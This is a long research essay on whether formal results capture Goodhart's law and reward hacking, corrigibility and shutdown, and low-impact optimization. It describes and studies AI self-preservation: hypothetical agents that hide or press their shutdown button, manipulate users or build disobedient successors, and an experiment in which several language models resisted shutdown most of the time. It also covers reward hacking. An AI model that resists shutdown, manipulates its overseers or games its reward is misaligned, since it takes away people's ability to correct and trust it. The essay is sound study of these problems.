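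A thicker-tailed error is worse when the error is independent of the true value, but dependence can reverse this. In one model that Majka and El-Mhamdi study, large errors tend to accompany small true values, and optimizing the proxy drives the true value to its minimum. This happens faster when the error has a lighter tail.

More recent accounts emphasize extremal failure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that strong optimization pushes models towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality determine the score. The models learn to look good under evaluation and seldom fail obviously. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents another theorem as a formalization of Goodhart's law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical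 amount of information about the true reward. An agent with limited capabilities can still improve on the status quo by following a suitable proxy.

### Do the definitions agree?

The three definitions from reinforcement learning give different answers in simple cases. Suppose optimization starts from a base policy with a true value of 10, and any proxy that initially helps also correlates with the true reward under that policy.

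| Effect of optimizing the proxy | Hackable (Skalse and colleagues) | Rise and fall (Karwowski and colleagues) | Worse than the base policy (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value rises to 20, then falls to 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value rises to 20, then falls to 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value only rises, but the proxy misranks two other policies | Yes | No | No |
| The proxy is the opposite of the true reward | Yes | No | No |

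The second row shows a real disagreement about what counts as failure. A company whose product improved and then got somewhat worse might say either that the metric had stopped working or that it had been worth using. The last row depends on whether a proxy that was always bad can be an example of the law, and the words "ceases to be" suggest that it can't.

Hackability comes closer to the third definition when the set of policies is small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to two policies, the best one under the proxy reward and a reference policy. The pair of rewards is then hackable only if the first policy is worse than the second under the true reward, which is almost the question that Laidlaw and colleagues ask.

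Even researchers working in the same framework use "strong" and "weak" Goodhart differently. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, the expected value fell from 9.99 towards 5 as the cut-off rose. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call this "strong", because among the top options a higher score predicts a lower value. Majka and El-Mhamdi would call it "weak", because they reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, which here is 0. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses El-Mhamdi and Hoang's older meaning.

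### Did the four types guide the theorems?

Most of the papers mention the four-part list only briefly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite it, then take their model from the economics of incomplete contracts. Skalse and colleagues, Karwowski and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite it as related work but don't set out to formalize any of its types. Kwa and colleagues don't cite it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use it most, sorting their findings under its four headings. People mostly matched the theorems to the list afterwards, so the fit is weak evidence that the list had identified the right divisions.

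The theorems also mostly concern noise and extreme scores, and the other two types on the list have received less attention. For causal failure, Manheim and Garrabrant drew diagrams of what happens when someone intervenes on the metric, on a shared cause of the metric and the goal, or on a step between them. Karwowski and colleagues mention a 2021 paper by Hal Ashton that shows by example that reinforcement learning can fail in this way. But Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, still treat the role of causality as a central question for anyone formalizing the law.

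Goodhart himself helped develop a formal model of adversarial failure. In a 2023 paper, he and Christopher Hennessy studied a regulator who makes predictions from data that the people concerned can manipulate to get a better decision. This is some evidence that strategic reactions were close to what he had in mind in 1975, though he wrote it almost fifty years later. We can learn little from the model about an AI system that deliberately manipulates its own training signal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect their results to capture such behaviour, because their AI models weren't capable enough, and warned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models were.

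### A split idea

Goodhart's law is best classed as "split", because its formal models describe several ideas. Independent definitions disagree about simple cases, and the disagreements are not just mistakes, since each definition can be used to answer a reasonable question. Someone choosing a proxy may want to know whether it could ever mislead, when to stop optimizing it, or whether using it will leave them worse off.

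Manheim and Garrabrant recognized that the law covered several mechanisms, and described them in ordinary words, before any of these theorems. But their categories differ from the distinctions in the theorems, where whether optimization helps or harms depends on how heavy the tails are, whether errors depend on true value, which resources are scarce and where the limits of possible behaviour lie. The popular slogan also fails to make a more basic distinction, between a measure becoming less informative and results on the goal getting worse. When errors are normally distributed, the measure becomes less informative but results on the goal don't get worse, so people who quoted the slogan as a warning of harm needed an extra assumption about the errors.

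## Did the shutdown theorems capture corrigibility?

People noticed Goodhart's law in things that had already gone wrong. Corrigibility is a property that researchers want future AI systems to have, so they had no clear examples to start from. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and said that this includes at least four things:

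- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

They then turned to a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, which they thought showed the difficulties of corrigibility in miniature. They admitted that they were "not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails", but proposed that the agent's utility function must do at least the following:

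1. make the agent shut down if someone presses the button
2. give it no reason to prevent people from pressing the button
3. give it no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it
4. make it build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise make it pursue its normal goal

Unlike the first list, the second leaves out changes to the agent other than shutdown, repairs to broken safeguards, and deception unrelated to the button. Most of the later theorems are about the second list.

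### Paying an agent not to care

Suppose the chess robot expects a value of 10 from playing, and its owner presses the button half the time. The simplest design gives the robot its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + c/2. The robot could instead hide the button, which takes some effort and leaves it with 9 for certain. Hiding the button is better than leaving it alone if c is below 8. The robot could also press the button itself and collect c, which is better than leaving it alone if c is above 10.

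The robot leaves the button alone when c is between 8 and 10. If hiding the button lowered the robot's utility by only 0.1, this safe range would shrink to between 9.8 and 10. The range also moves with the robot's prospects from playing. With c set at 9, the robot will hide the button if those prospects rise to 20 and press it if they fall to 5.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had looked for a way round a similar problem. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it was somehow indifferent. Soares and colleagues examined a version of this idea in which the reward for shutting down varies with the agent's first action, a. When somebody presses the button, the agent gets its shutdown utility plus a correction:

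f(a) = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if somebody does

Both expectations assume that the agent has taken action a. The first part of the correction makes up for everything the agent loses by being shut down, so it has no reason to protect itself. The second part cancels whatever it would gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to seek shutdown. If the chess robot leaves the button alone, it expects 10 whether or not its owner presses the button. It would expect only 9 in both cases if it hid the button, so it leaves the button alone. After a press, the robot can no longer change f(a), so all it can do is shut down as well as possible.

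The correction causes trouble when the robot builds something. Suppose it is writing software for a second machine, and adding code to make that machine obey the shutdown button would lower the robot's expected chess value from 10 to 9.9. If it leaves the code out and someone presses the button, the consequences may be terrible, say a shutdown utility of −1,000, but the correction then rises to 1,010 and the total is still 10. The robot therefore leaves the code out. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a wiki page on the technique, lists among its aims an AI that wants to preserve its switch even when it can modify itself, but an agent with this formula won't give up any expected value to do so.

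The formula also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected normal utility, given that the button isn't pressed, is then 10, and the correction makes the agent value the case where the button is pressed at 10 too. So it builds the arm, as though arranging to shut down after tails could prevent tails.

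### What the 2015 paper proved

Soares and colleagues proved six short theorems in a model with one action, one observation and another action. Two show that a badly chosen fixed reward makes the agent sacrifice utility to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. Three show that an agent made indifferent to the press shuts down when told to, won't sacrifice utility to change the probability of a press, and before any press acts exactly like an agent that is sure nobody will press the button. The last shows that the indifferent agent will give up any amount of shutdown utility for any gain in normal utility, however small.

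They wrote that "it seems possible that no simple combination" of normal and shutdown utility would work, but they did not prove that corrigibility is impossible, or even that the five requirements conflict. They thought the problem with the coin might be fixable, while the problem with the second machine looked harder because it comes from the compensation itself. They also saw a tension between the last two requirements, since nobody had said how much of its normal goal an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors obedient.

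A later method called causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt (2023) describe in *Human Control*, fixes part of this. The agent considers what would happen if an outsider set the button to pressed or unpressed, whatever the agent had done. The agent then gains nothing by building the arm, because setting the button to unpressed doesn't make the coin land heads. It also plans for the case where someone presses the button, so it has a reason to make the second machine obey. But it still has no reason to keep people properly informed.

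The theorems about manipulation cover only actions that require the agent to give something up and that change the probability that the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that an honest action can fit this description. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new machine obedient, and its programmers might then feel less need to press the button. Some kinds of manipulation don't fit the description. The paper doesn't define manipulation, although avoiding it is one of the four parts of corrigibility.

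### Asking because you might be wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach, using a robot that is designed to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth 3 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is real, they will approve the plan if it is good and reject it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, and the robot defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan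 could be either good or bad.

Neth (2025) raises two objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The first is that a robot may not value learning. The proof assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a sensible robot should allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly.

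Neth's other objection is that the robot may get a misleading signal, because it mishears the human's answer or because the human lies or is self-deceived about what they want. If the human in the example gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring is worth 1.8(1 − ε) − 1.6ε, or 1.8 − 3.4ε. This is above 0.2 until ε reaches about 47%, so here the robot defers to even a very unreliable human.

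A robot that is more confident in its plan has less reason to ask first. In Neth's example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves the booking 90% of the time and its average value is then 45. Once the chance of a wrong answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking, and does so.

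If the chance of error is 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening, as long as it can ignore the answer. Alice's "no" is then more likely to be right than wrong, but cancelling a good booking would lose more than making a bad one, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8 after a "no". So a robot can value information about what people want and still overrule them.

Neth adds that the approach was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right goal, but they now have to give the robot the right initial beliefs about people, which may be just as hard. Garber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when the robot and the human each have information the other lacks, letting them share a limited amount of it can make the robot defer less.

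The robot in this game defers because it expects the human to know better. Corrigibility as described in 2015, however, was supposed to work even when the agent disagrees with its programmers about what it should do. Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty about goals. Their example was an agent that maximizes people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

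### When does an agent leave the button alone?

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved more general results, without assuming that the agent has a utility function. In the setting of the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press, for example to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The theorem has six assumptions:

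- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and takes this into account now.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** it doesn't mind if probability moves between two prospects that it values equally.
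- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting that prospect instead of the other.

The conclusion is that an agent that prefers staying on to being shut down will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. This depends mainly on Better Chances, which implies that if the chess robot prefers playing to being off, it also prefers a 90% chance of playing to a 50% chance. Unlike the theorems about POWER, this result doesn't depend on how we count goals.

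The First Theorem leaves open the possibility that an agent might have no preference about being shut down. Thornley's Second Theorem shows how limited this possibility is if the agent's preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Suppose an agent collects facts, and can find 0 to 5 of them in either a short life or a long one. Between lives of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can value the two lives equally in at most 6. For example, if it values a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4 facts equally, it must prefer a long life with 5 facts to either.

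The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to control the button. An agent that would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first may give up those 50 to avoid being shut down before the second step. An agent has to be somewhat patient to be useful, so there is a tradeoff between usefulness and safety.

Thornley presents these theorems as a guide to what has to change, though they are sometimes called impossibility results. As with Kleinberg's axioms for clustering, they don't settle which assumption to give up. Armstrong's indifferent agents give up Option Set Independence, because their correction varies with the situation. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up completeness.

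Thornley explains incomplete preferences with ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No assignment of numbers to the three flavours fits these preferences, because pistachio would have to equal two different numbers. Thornley wants agents to treat lives of different lengths this way. An agent would prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, but have no preference between any short life and any long one, however many facts each contains. He defines having no preference as choosing at random.

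Thornley's agent can satisfy all six of the First Theorem's assumptions, which don't include completeness, and still not try to affect whether the button is pressed, because the theorem applies only to an agent that prefers being on or being off. Dropping completeness removes the Second Theorem's reason for thinking that agents without such a preference are rare. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will maximize expected utility as if it couldn't affect how long it lasts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human, and also concludes that the AI's preferences should be incomplete, so dropping completeness is compatible with uncertainty about what people want.

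Thornley and colleagues train such an agent by lowering its reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and preventing it from remembering its earlier choices. The method worked on simple agents, but Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that it sacrifices too much performance. He describes a small grid where an agent collects coins and can press a button to last five steps instead of two. An ordinary agent presses the button if doing so lets it collect more coins. An agent trained with this method presses it about half the time, however many coins it loses by stopping early. Whether this is a fault depends on the task, because designers who want the agent to leave decisions about its lifespan to them should expect it to miss some coins.

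### One reward or five?

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states an impossibility result for agents that maximize a single stream of reward in environments with three features. The agent can switch itself off, after which its reward is zero forever. It can also tamper with its reward, permanently fixing the reward at more than twice the highest normal level. Finally, some states that people consider catastrophic give the agent positive reward.

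If the chess robot normally gets a reward of at most 1 per step, it can rewire itself to get, say, 2.1 per step forever. It then loses 2.1 per step if it accepts shutdown. Even without rewiring, it gets more reward in a catastrophe than when it is off. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five shutdown requirements across these environments.

Nayebi's result depends heavily on its assumptions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent from a 2016 paper that gets zero reward when it is off and negative reward everywhere else. This agent uses a single reward function and doesn't resist shutdown, but it is useless because it shuts itself down immediately. Nayebi excludes it by assuming that catastrophes are rewarding.

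Nayebi's solution is a weighted sum of five rewards. From highest to lowest priority, they are for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, for example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the conditions of his main theorem for a single decision. An agent that acts without waiting for permission gets −1 instead of 1 for deferring, so it loses 14 points. It can gain at most 8 points on truthfulness, 3 on caution and 2 on the task, a total of 13, so waiting scores higher.

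The agent still maximizes one number, although Nayebi describes his solution as replacing a single reward with separate ones. The solution instead drops the assumption that this number doesn't depend on whether the agent defers. Once deferring counts for more than everything that competes with it, the best policy is, unsurprisingly, to defer. The difficult part is now defining the five rewards properly.

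Two of the definitions don't fit the 2015 description very well. The truthfulness reward requires only that the agent's statements be true, so an agent could still manipulate people by choosing which truths to tell them. Soares and colleagues had warned that penalties for deception give an agent a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

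In the single-decision version, the reward for keeping the off switch working penalizes any change in how likely the switch is to work. Taken literally, it penalizes an agent as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one, even though a corrigible agent was supposed to repair a broken switch.

### Three parts left out

Thorstad points out that the usual shutdown problem covers only the first of the four parts of corrigibility and leaves out non-deception and the repair and preservation of safeguards. Thornley makes much the same point in a footnote and calls his own property "shutdownability". The five shutdown requirements were a minimum for one small problem in 2015, but a decade later Nayebi lists them under the heading "Corrigibility" and uses them as the definition.

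The table compares the 2015 description with three later targets. "Instructability" is Carey and Everitt's term for a form of corrigibility that concerns only shutdown.

| Part of the 2015 description | Shutdownability (Thornley) | Instructability (Carey and Everitt) | Ranked rewards (Nayebi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accept other alterations | No | No | No |
| Avoid manipulation and deception | Only about the button | Only to avoid shutdown | Rules out false statements |
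| Repair safeguards | No | As far as shutdown requires | Penalizes changing the switch |
| Keep new systems correctable | Not separately | For shutdown | For shutdown |

People also disagree about whether an agent should seek shutdown. Soares and colleagues didn't want it to, because it might threaten people or do damage to make them press the button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, think this problem isn't so serious and recommend building agents that want to be shut down. If such an agent learned to escape human control, it would use its freedom to turn itself off. Thorstad also drops the requirement that an agent not seek shutdown, since perhaps an agent should encourage people to stop it if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

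Thorstad also thinks that the formal setting leaves out the request that makes shutdown a correction. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting, but would rather drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to stay on but also prefer to stop when asked. A request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had ignored a request. Such an agent would violate the assumption that an agent doesn't mind having interfered with the button.

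Thornley had considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but doubted that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button, make threats or enlist other agents. It might block the button anyway if it stood to gain enough. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent otherwise cares very little about what people want. They disagree about what training will produce, which none of the theorems settles.

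### Obedient, well-meaning or unobstructive

Carey and Everitt tried to define corrigibility for shutdown precisely, and found several properties that are easy to confuse. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. It must be obedient, meaning that it and anything it has built shut down on request. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever their information suggests it would be better. And it must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not leave people below some neutral level of welfare, because otherwise it could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

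An agent is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever that would be better given what the human knows, whether or not anyone has asked it to. An agent is non-obstructive if people would do at least as well with it on as with it off, even if their values changed and they gave it different instructions as a result.

Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that can manipulate a user's decision to end a conversation. One version works out what the user really wants, manipulates them into asking for the opposite, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down exactly when it should, so it is shutdown aligned. But if the user's values change and they now simply want the chatbot to obey, it is worth −1 to them, less than the 0 they would get with it off. That makes it obstructive, and hardly anyone would call it corrigible.

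Every instructable agent is shutdown aligned, but this chatbot is shutdown aligned without being instructable. Carey and Everitt also prove that an agent is obedient and keeps people vigilant exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change of values that doesn't make people less vigilant. This doesn't require caution, so a non-obstructive agent can still make itself indispensable. Finally, they prove that instructable agents never leave people below the neutral level on average.

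Carey and Everitt themselves explain how instructability differs from the 2015 idea. An instructable agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would still want it to continue. Soares and colleagues asked that an agent not *attempt* to manipulate anyone, which concerns its intentions. Instructability is easier to test because it concerns only the agent's actions and their results. But it also depends on the human, so the same agent can be instructable with an attentive supervisor and not with a careless one.

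### Readers who meant something else

Koen Holtman proved properties of an agent with a shutdown button under the name "corrigibility". He learned afterwards that readers meant many different things by the word, as he reported in an exchange with Turner. Such a proof can be correct and still not cover what some readers mean by corrigibility, such as honesty about one's own faults or helping people to notice mistakes.

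Max Harms tried to formalize something closer to the broad idea that a corrigible AI leaves people in control. The formula scored an AI, roughly, by how much people's choices mattered. The score was how good the result is by people's values when they act on those values, minus how good it would be by the same values if they acted on different ones.

Suppose these two results are worth 10 and 6 in an ordinary world, for a score of 4. An AI could rearrange the world so that the right choice leads to a result worth −50 and any other choice to one worth −200. Its score would be −50 − (−200) = 150. People's choices would matter much more, but every result would be worse. Subtracting a very bad result raises the score, so the AI is rewarded for making mistakes disastrous. Harms withdrew the formula after finding that it rewarded ruining the world.

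The mistake resembles the castaway's definition of information as a rise in confidence. The formula gives sensible answers in ordinary examples, where people's choices matter more because they have more good options. It goes wrong when someone makes the bad options worse, since that also makes choices matter more. This flaw might be acceptable in a definition that only described control, but not in one that an AI is supposed to maximize.

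### Models that kept working

Thorstad describes a shutdown experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, they told the models that using the command again would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

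An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when they also told the models that complying meant continuing to use the command. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

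These experiments are better evidence of how some models handle conflicting or unclear instructions than of what corrigibility is. They test obedience to one kind of request, not whether a model would repair a safeguard or keep its successors correctable. The reply does bear on the concept, because a model that keeps working because it thinks the user wants the problems finished may behave just like one that is trying to stay on. The 2015 description would distinguish the two because it mentions what an agent attempts to do, while a definition based only on behaviour would count both as resisting.

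### A narrowed idea, and a divided word

Under the 2015 description, a robot that notices its off switch has come loose while its owner is away should fix the switch or tell the owner. An agent with the indifference formula won't use any resources to do either. Shutdownability doesn't require either, and Nayebi's reward for keeping the switch working penalizes the repair. Only instructability clearly requires a working switch, if the owner may want to use it. This is one of the few cases people agreed on before anyone proved a theorem, and most of the formal versions get it wrong or leave it out.

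Someone who saw the mathematics without the names would probably not think of corrigibility. The off-switch game looks like a theorem about asking an expert, and Thornley's condition looks like indifference to how long one lives. Soares and colleagues had hoped for a system that in some sense understands that it may be flawed. They said they were not close to formalizing this, and none of these results does so.

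The informal warning that agents would resist shutdown by default fares better. Soares and colleagues expected this, as did Omohundro, and Thornley showed that it is true of any agent that meets his six conditions and prefers to stay on. He also identified what designers could change, which the informal argument didn't.

The shutdown theorems narrowed the idea of corrigibility. They make one part of it much clearer and leave out the rest, usually explicitly. The word has probably split into several meanings, since people use it for obedience, for deferring under uncertainty and for leaving people in control, and an agent can have one of these properties without the others. The people who introduced the idea said in 2015 that they didn't yet know what it required, so it would be unfair to say that the theorems exposed a confusion nobody had noticed.

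## Did impact measures and quantilizers capture low impact and mild optimization?

A corrigible agent lets people correct its mistakes. Researchers have also looked for agents whose mistakes would do little harm, guided by two informal ideas. Low impact means doing a task without large side effects, so a robot sent to fetch coffee doesn't knock over a vase in its way. Mild optimization means pursuing an objective without pushing it to its extreme, so the robot doesn't take over the coffee shop to make sure the coffee arrives.

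### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, began with goals such as filtering spam, which a very powerful AI could achieve by shutting down the internet. Designers could list everything the AI must not do, but the list would have to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein instead gave the AI the utility function

U = u − μR

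where u scores the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how much that matters. Their AI turns on only if a signal gets through an unreliable wire. Informally, its impact is low if the world where the signal gets through is "not too dissimilar" from the world where it doesn't.

Everything an AI does changes the world a little, and chaotic processes such as the weather magnify the changes. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then swings a very close election partly because of eating apricots instead of biscuits. They didn't want to count this as high impact, because all sorts of small events could have swung the result. They therefore compared probabilities, and proposed several versions of R, including these:

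- **Coarse graining:** ask billions of questions about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and compare the probability of each complete set of answers with the AI on and off.
- **Importance:** take many utility functions and check whether knowing that the AI was on changes the expected value of any of them.
- **Undetectability:** work out how much data about the future an ideal observer would need to tell that the AI had been on.

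These measures can give different results. If a robot burns the only copy of a diary nobody has read, an observer fifty years later may find no trace of the burning, but it still lowers utility under any utility function that values the diary.

The details of each formula matter too. For coarse graining, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested measuring impact as the largest change in the probability of any single set of answers. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions, and without the AI every set of answers is equally likely, at about one in a million. An AI that fixes ten of the answers and leaves the rest to chance raises 1,024 of the sets to about one in a thousand each and makes the others impossible. The largest change is below 0.001, although the AI has fixed half the answers. Adding up all the increases instead gives 0.999.

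Armstrong and Levinstein also doubted that anyone could find the right μ by starting high and lowering it until the AI did something. The AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There might even be no safe setting, since news that the AI had acted at all could spread and change the future.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" points out that people want low negative impact, not low impact overall. In its example, two AIs help deflect an asteroid by each computing one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each AI acts as if the other were off and the laser would miss, so it can count its own output as low-impact. The scheme is ingenious, but designers need it only because the impact measure treats saving the Earth as a side effect.

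### Keeping options open

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave two examples that a good definition should treat differently. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Their relative reachability measure is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, compared with a baseline. They designed it to replace a cruder measure that gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

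Relative reachability still only weakly distinguishes between large breakages. Suppose a room has a hundred vases, the states differ only in which vases are intact, and the measure ignores how long it takes to reach a state. Breaking one vase makes half of the states unreachable, and breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first vase therefore adds 0.5 to the penalty, the first ten bring it to 0.999, and the other ninety add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others, which would help, but someone would then have to specify which states matter.

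Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions as well as the one for its task. It penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could do on those auxiliary goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent can get on auxiliary goal i if it first takes action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

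Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, having an intact vase and being near the window. It could get 10 on each if it did nothing, so the denominator is 20. Walking straight to its destination would break the vase but bring the robot closer to the window. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the robot goes around the vase.

| Action | Task reward | Vase goal | Window goal | Penalty before λ | Total |
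|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 1 | 0 | 11 | (10 + 1)/20 = 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Walk around it | 0.9 | 10 | 10.5 | (0 + 0.5)/20 = 0.025 | 0.88 |

If λ were below about 0.19, the robot would break the vase to save time. It would also break the vase at λ = 0.67 if there were no way around it, since 0.63 is better than nothing. That result is right if the robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, but wrong if an heirloom is blocking a narrow corridor. Designers have to distinguish these cases through the rewards or the choice of auxiliary goals.

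The auxiliary goals don't have to mention vases. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues assigned rewards to states at random, and as few as five of these reward functions were enough to prevent side effects. They took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. If so, preserving the agent's ability to achieve random goals also preserves its ability to achieve the goal the designers intended.

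### What would have happened otherwise?

An impact measure has to compare the present with a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on cases where the right behaviour is obvious. In one, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and the robot should leave it alone. In another, a vase will fall off a belt and break unless the robot removes it. The robot earns a reward for removing the vase, and should then leave it safe. The table shows the typical results for relative reachability and AUP's measure.

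| Baseline | Compares the present with | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | Takes it off the belt | Leaves it safe |
| Inaction | The world if the robot had never acted | Leaves it alone | Puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the robot had skipped its last action | Leaves it alone | Leaves it safe |

With the starting-state baseline, the robot gets a penalty when the customer eats the sushi, because eating can't be reversed. With the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot keeps getting a penalty as long as the vase survives. It therefore collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then undoes the rescue. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot only once for each action, so the robot gains nothing by undoing a good one.

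Undoing an effect is sometimes right, though. A robot that opens a fridge to get milk should close it again. Under the stepwise baseline, it has already incurred the penalty for opening the door and gains nothing by closing it. Under the formula, closing the fridge is like putting the vase back on the belt, since both reverse an earlier change. People distinguish them by what they wanted in the first place. Krakovna and colleagues also noted that if a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with the baseline.

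Turner and colleagues also had to adjust the comparison for delayed effects. Suppose an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a value of 250. Doing nothing has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the real choice is between staying on and shutting down. They addressed this by comparing what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing after either choice.

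They also found that the penalty has to cover both gains and losses in ability. An agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to achieve its auxiliary goals, so penalizing only losses doesn't discourage escape. With both changes, AUP passed all five of their small tests, while relative reachability with its original inaction baseline failed two. They expected relative reachability to pass too if it used the same baseline and counted gains. Krakovna and colleagues warned that penalizing gains can discourage useful changes.

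### A helper without a penalty

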